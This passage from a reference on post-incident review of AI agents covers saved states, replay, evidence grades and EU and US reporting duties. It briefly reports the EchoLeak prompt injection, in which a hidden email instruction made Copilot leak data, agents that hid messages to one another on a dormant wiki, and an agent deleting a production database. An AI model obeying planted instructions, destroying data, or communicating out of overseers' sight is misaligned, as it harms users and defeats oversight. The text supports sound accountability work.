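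Saved states take up the most space, so companies need a rule for when to make them. Zhao and colleagues worked out the smallest useful set for gates that block any command with a risk score above a threshold, before anyone knows which threshold a reviewer will want to test. The company needs to save a state only before a command that scores higher than both the lowest threshold under consideration and every earlier command. Suppose the lowest threshold is 0.5 and five commands score 0.3, 0.6, 0.55, 0.8 and 0.7. The company saves a state before the second and fourth commands. It can skip the third because any gate that blocks 0.55 would already have blocked 0.6.

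Saving a state before each command that deletes or overwrites data would let reviewers test a confirmation rule. One more state, saved at the start of the task, would let them test a different model or prompt.

### What Ezell and colleagues recommend

Ezell and colleagues separate what every incident report should include from what developers and deployers should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

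| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | A redacted log, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and settings such as temperature and seed | Documentation of training, evaluation and safeguards, and a log of changes for each new version |
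| Tools | Each tool's name, version, functions, instructions and access requirements | What the agent asked of each tool, what came back, how the agent got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

Ezell and colleagues compiled this list to help investigators find causes. To test counterfactual claims as well, reviewers need a state from which the agent can continue. For an exact replay, they also need the position of each random number stream at that point.

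The model's written reasoning can matter even when reviewers are choosing which alternative to test. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data, a flaw they called EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues point out that Copilot may have failed to tell the instructions from a genuine request, or may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The public accounts leave both possibilities open. A better warning about malicious emails might help in the first case but not in the second.

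Companies also have to decide how long to keep records. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. They recommend a similar arrangement for other developers, with longer storage for agents that make financial decisions or can access users' accounts, even if nothing has gone wrong. A coding agent with a production password belongs in the same group.

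Thirty days can be too short a time to keep records. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant wiki for two months and passed messages to one another there, and outside researchers discovered it before OpenAI did. Under a 30-day limit, the records of the first weeks would already have been deleted. Companies also can't rely on automatic alerts to tell them when to start saving evidence. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

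### The order of work after an incident

Zhao and colleagues' procedure for approving a change has five steps: declare the change and the decision rule, replay the log, identify what it establishes, resolve the rest with reruns or bounds, and decide. Reviewers can follow much the same order, but they have to protect the evidence first.

1. Contain the harm and preserve the records. The company copies the affected machines, suspends automatic deletion of logs and finds out when the provider plans to retire the model.
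2. Write down the claim, the alternative policy and the outcome before running any tests. If nobody can describe the alternative well enough to run it, write "not established" and stop.
3. Check whether the agent could have caused the harm at all under the alternative. If it had no remaining route, the alternative would have prevented the harm, and reviewers need no reruns.
4. Replay the log up to the first deviation. If the two policies never differ, or the alternative ends the run before the harm, the log answers the question.
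5. Rerun both policies from a saved state, and measure how well restored runs agree with the original. If nobody can restore or rebuild the state, and the logs contain no comparable runs, write "not established" for the harm rates and for everything that depends on them.
6. Calculate the range for the original run. If the whole range lies on one side of the threshold that matters, such as a court's one half, report that result.
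7. If the range includes the threshold, look for further facts about the run, and then for an argument about how the alternative would have worked. If these do not settle the matter, write "not established" and give the range.

An operator who only wants to prevent a recurrence can stop after the fifth step. A reviewer who continues to the seventh will be tempted to pick a noise model just to finish, and should stop when the only reason left for an assumption is that it produces an answer.

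The phrase "not established" needs the range beside it, or readers may take it to mean that the rule would have made no difference.

More reruns cannot make up for a restored copy that differs too much from the original system. Suppose reviewers can show only that each harm rate in the copy is within five percentage points of the rate in the original system. Measured rates of 30% and 20% could then reflect a true rate of 25% under both policies, so the confirmation rule might have no effect. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues prove that reviewers cannot reliably certify that a harm rate is below a limit, however many reruns they do, once restoration error could account for the whole gap between the rate and the limit.

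### Four grades and a short form

Reviewers can give each claim one of four grades. The grades are this reference's own synthesis, and no regulator or standards body has adopted them.

| Grade | What the reviewers have |
|---|---|
| Read from the log | A recorded run, or a record of the agent's permissions, that settles the claim without reruns |
| Rerun with a certificate | Harm rates under both policies from a saved state, and a measured rate at which restored runs agree with the original |
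| Bounded | A range that holds under every noise model the reviewers have not ruled out |
| Dependent on a noise model | A single figure or narrower range that another plausible assumption about chance would change |

A grade describes the kind of evidence, not the size of the effect or the answer to the question. A bounded claim can settle a lawsuit if its range is 60% to 100%, while a certified rerun may show only that a rule lowers deletions from 30% of runs to 29%. If reviewers reran the agent but never checked the restoration, they should report the result as provisional rather than give it the second grade.

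The report form then needs only a few lines per claim. The form below is for the deleted database and assumes that the reviewers repeated the recorded commands in each restored copy and got the recorded results.

| | The delete command | Future runs | The original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The rule would have paused the command and sent a request | The rule makes deletions of the production database rarer | The database would have survived under the rule |
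| Alternative policy | An engineer must confirm every deletion, from the saved state onward; same model, prompt and passwords | The same | The same |
| Evidence grade | Read from the log | Rerun with a certificate | Bounded |
| Range | 100% | A fall from 30% to 20% of runs | 33% to 100% |
| Verdict | Established | Established for situations like the saved state | Not established |
| Assumptions | The agent did not know about the rule | Restored copies behave like the original system; the stand-in approves requests about as often as real engineers do | The same as for future runs, with none about noise |
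| What would change the verdict | Evidence that the command used a route the rule did not cover | Records showing that engineers approve almost every request | Records showing that the engineer was free that night, or reruns showing what the rule catches first |

Of the two kinds of evidence in the bottom right corner, records showing that the engineer was free would raise the range to between 67% and 100%, while the reruns alone could lower it to between 33% and 40%. The company and its customers can both see from the form what to look for next.

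A reviewer who wants to give a court a single figure can add a fourth column. Under monotonicity, the entry would be 33%, with the grade "dependent on a noise model". The entry should also include the reason for the assumption and the date the reviewer chose it. Zhao and colleagues warn that a company could favour approval of a change by how it chooses the margin or scores a stopped run, and they recommend declaring such choices before seeing any results. A reviewer can likewise fill in every field in the form except the range and the verdict before seeing any results.

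### The norm proposed by Pakhomov and Nijkamp

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp also propose a reporting norm. Anyone who blames a failure on something in the agent's history would have to rerun that failure with the suspected cause removed or changed, or use a method that other researchers have validated on failures tested this way.

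Reviewers would also publish a replay certificate suited to the claim, and for claims about rates they would fix the acceptable margin in advance. Finally, they would have to show that their check can detect a faulty copy. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's check caught all 45 single-field changes they made to snapshots, though it could not have detected anything missing from the snapshots.

The grade "rerun with a certificate" borrows from this norm. But the norm only distinguishes claims verified by an intervention from claims that aren't, which is too coarse for a post-incident review. Certified reruns of the database deletion would pass, even though they don't show whether the rule would have saved the database in the original run. The norm would also be too strict if reviewers applied it to every claim about a policy, because they don't need an experiment to show that a rule that ended the run would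 have prevented the later harm.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet applied the norm themselves, but one of their measurements shows how misleading it can be to count causes across many incidents. In a benchmark of attacks on agents, 84.6% of the tasks were designed to deliver the attack through the response of a service the agent had called, and 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived that way. The high share of successes is therefore not evidence that such responses are especially dangerous. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for attacks through service responses, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data do not show a difference. A regulator who tallied the causes named in incident reports could be misled in the same way and learn mainly which kinds of agent companies use most.

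### Legal duties in late 2026

*Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), part of the European Union's AI Act, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The link can be indirect, since the Act's definition, quoted in the European Commission's draft guidance (2025), covers incidents to which a system "directly or indirectly leads".

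This causal link concerns whether the system contributed to the harm. In the database case, that is immediately clear from the log, which records the agent's delete command. If Article 73 applied, the provider would have to report the deletion long before anyone knew whether a confirmation rule would have prevented it.

A general coding agent would probably not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July postponed the obligations for high-risk systems listed in Annex III from that date to 2 December 2027. Reports under Article 73 will probably be rare until then.

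Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55, and the Commission is already enforcing it. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines in the Commission's template:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
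| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The provider then updates the report every four weeks and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed in full, sets matching deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the code that required reports to include the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and the factors that contributed to the system's harmful outputs. Under this wording, a provider could honestly answer "not established", but it could also comply without testing any alternative policy.

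Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete information and for late or missing safeguards. Which incidents providers must report is still unclear. TNW points out that misbehaviour without measurable harm, as in the wiki case, has no obvious reporting deadline. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, and that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require one.

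The Commission has also begun to ask about prevention. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. A company could answer the last question with harm rates measured before and after each change, which would be much more informative than a list of new safeguards.

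American state laws cover far fewer incidents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The deleted database would fit none of the four. California gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

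Reports under these laws need little more than the date and a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena also object that the duty to report may depend on the developer first deciding whether a model was deceptive, which is the kind of question a report is meant to answer. A law that required a settled counterfactual would have the same flaw. It would be better to base the duty to report on what happened, accept "not established" in the first version, and ask for an update once reviewers have finished their reruns.

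### Is this too much to ask?

A full review of a minor incident would often take more work than it was worth. Detecting a fall from 30% to 20% takes about 586 reruns, which is practical if each lasts a few minutes but not if each lasts a day. Reviewers can reduce the work by stopping once they can answer the question from the log, or by rerunning a random sample of the continuations that the log leaves open. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the reruns used about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach the same decisions reliably. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for incidents that need no rapid response.

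Privacy is a more serious difficulty, because logs and saved states can contain customers' data. Companies can remove much of this data and still evaluate a rule that stops the agent. Zhao and colleagues tested a log of 300 runs that kept only the risk scores, the outcomes, and the harm and cost at each step, and got the same upper limit on the harm rate as with the complete record. But reviewers can't rerun an agent without the text it read, and a saved state of the production system contains the production data. Companies will have to encrypt both, restrict access to them and delete them after a fixed period. If a company has promised a customer that it will store nothing, some claims will remain untestable, and the reviewer should mark them "not established" and give that reason.

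Trade secrets are easier to protect. The completed form contains no source code or full prompts, so a company could publish it and show the underlying records only to an independent evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers let investigators work with sensitive models on site or through a special interface. Outside readers would still have to trust the evaluator.

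Reviewers may be unable to replay a closed model's run exactly on a hosted service, even with the company's full cooperation. They can still measure harm rates while the provider offers the model, and calculate the range from those rates.

A company may also be better off in court without good records. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting incidents. In the database case, a record showing that the engineer was free that night would help the customers' case, so the company has a reason not to keep one. Companies are therefore likely to keep the weakest voluntary records where customers need them most, so regulators or customers' contracts should require the essential records in advance.

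A careful review could delay urgent repairs. A company should copy the affected machines before repairing them, partly because Article 73 forbids providers of high-risk systems from altering a system during an investigation in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless they first inform the authorities. If reporting would delay the repairs, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at the start and a thorough report once the company has dealt with the incident.

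A company can make repairs before reviewers reach a verdict on the original run, even if that entry stays at "not established" permanently. In the database case, the company can withdraw the agent's production password on the day of the deletion, which closes that route whatever reviewers later conclude about confirmation. It can justify the confirmation rule by the fall from 30% to 20%, or adopt the rule sooner as a precaution, since the rule is easy to reverse if the reruns show no benefit.
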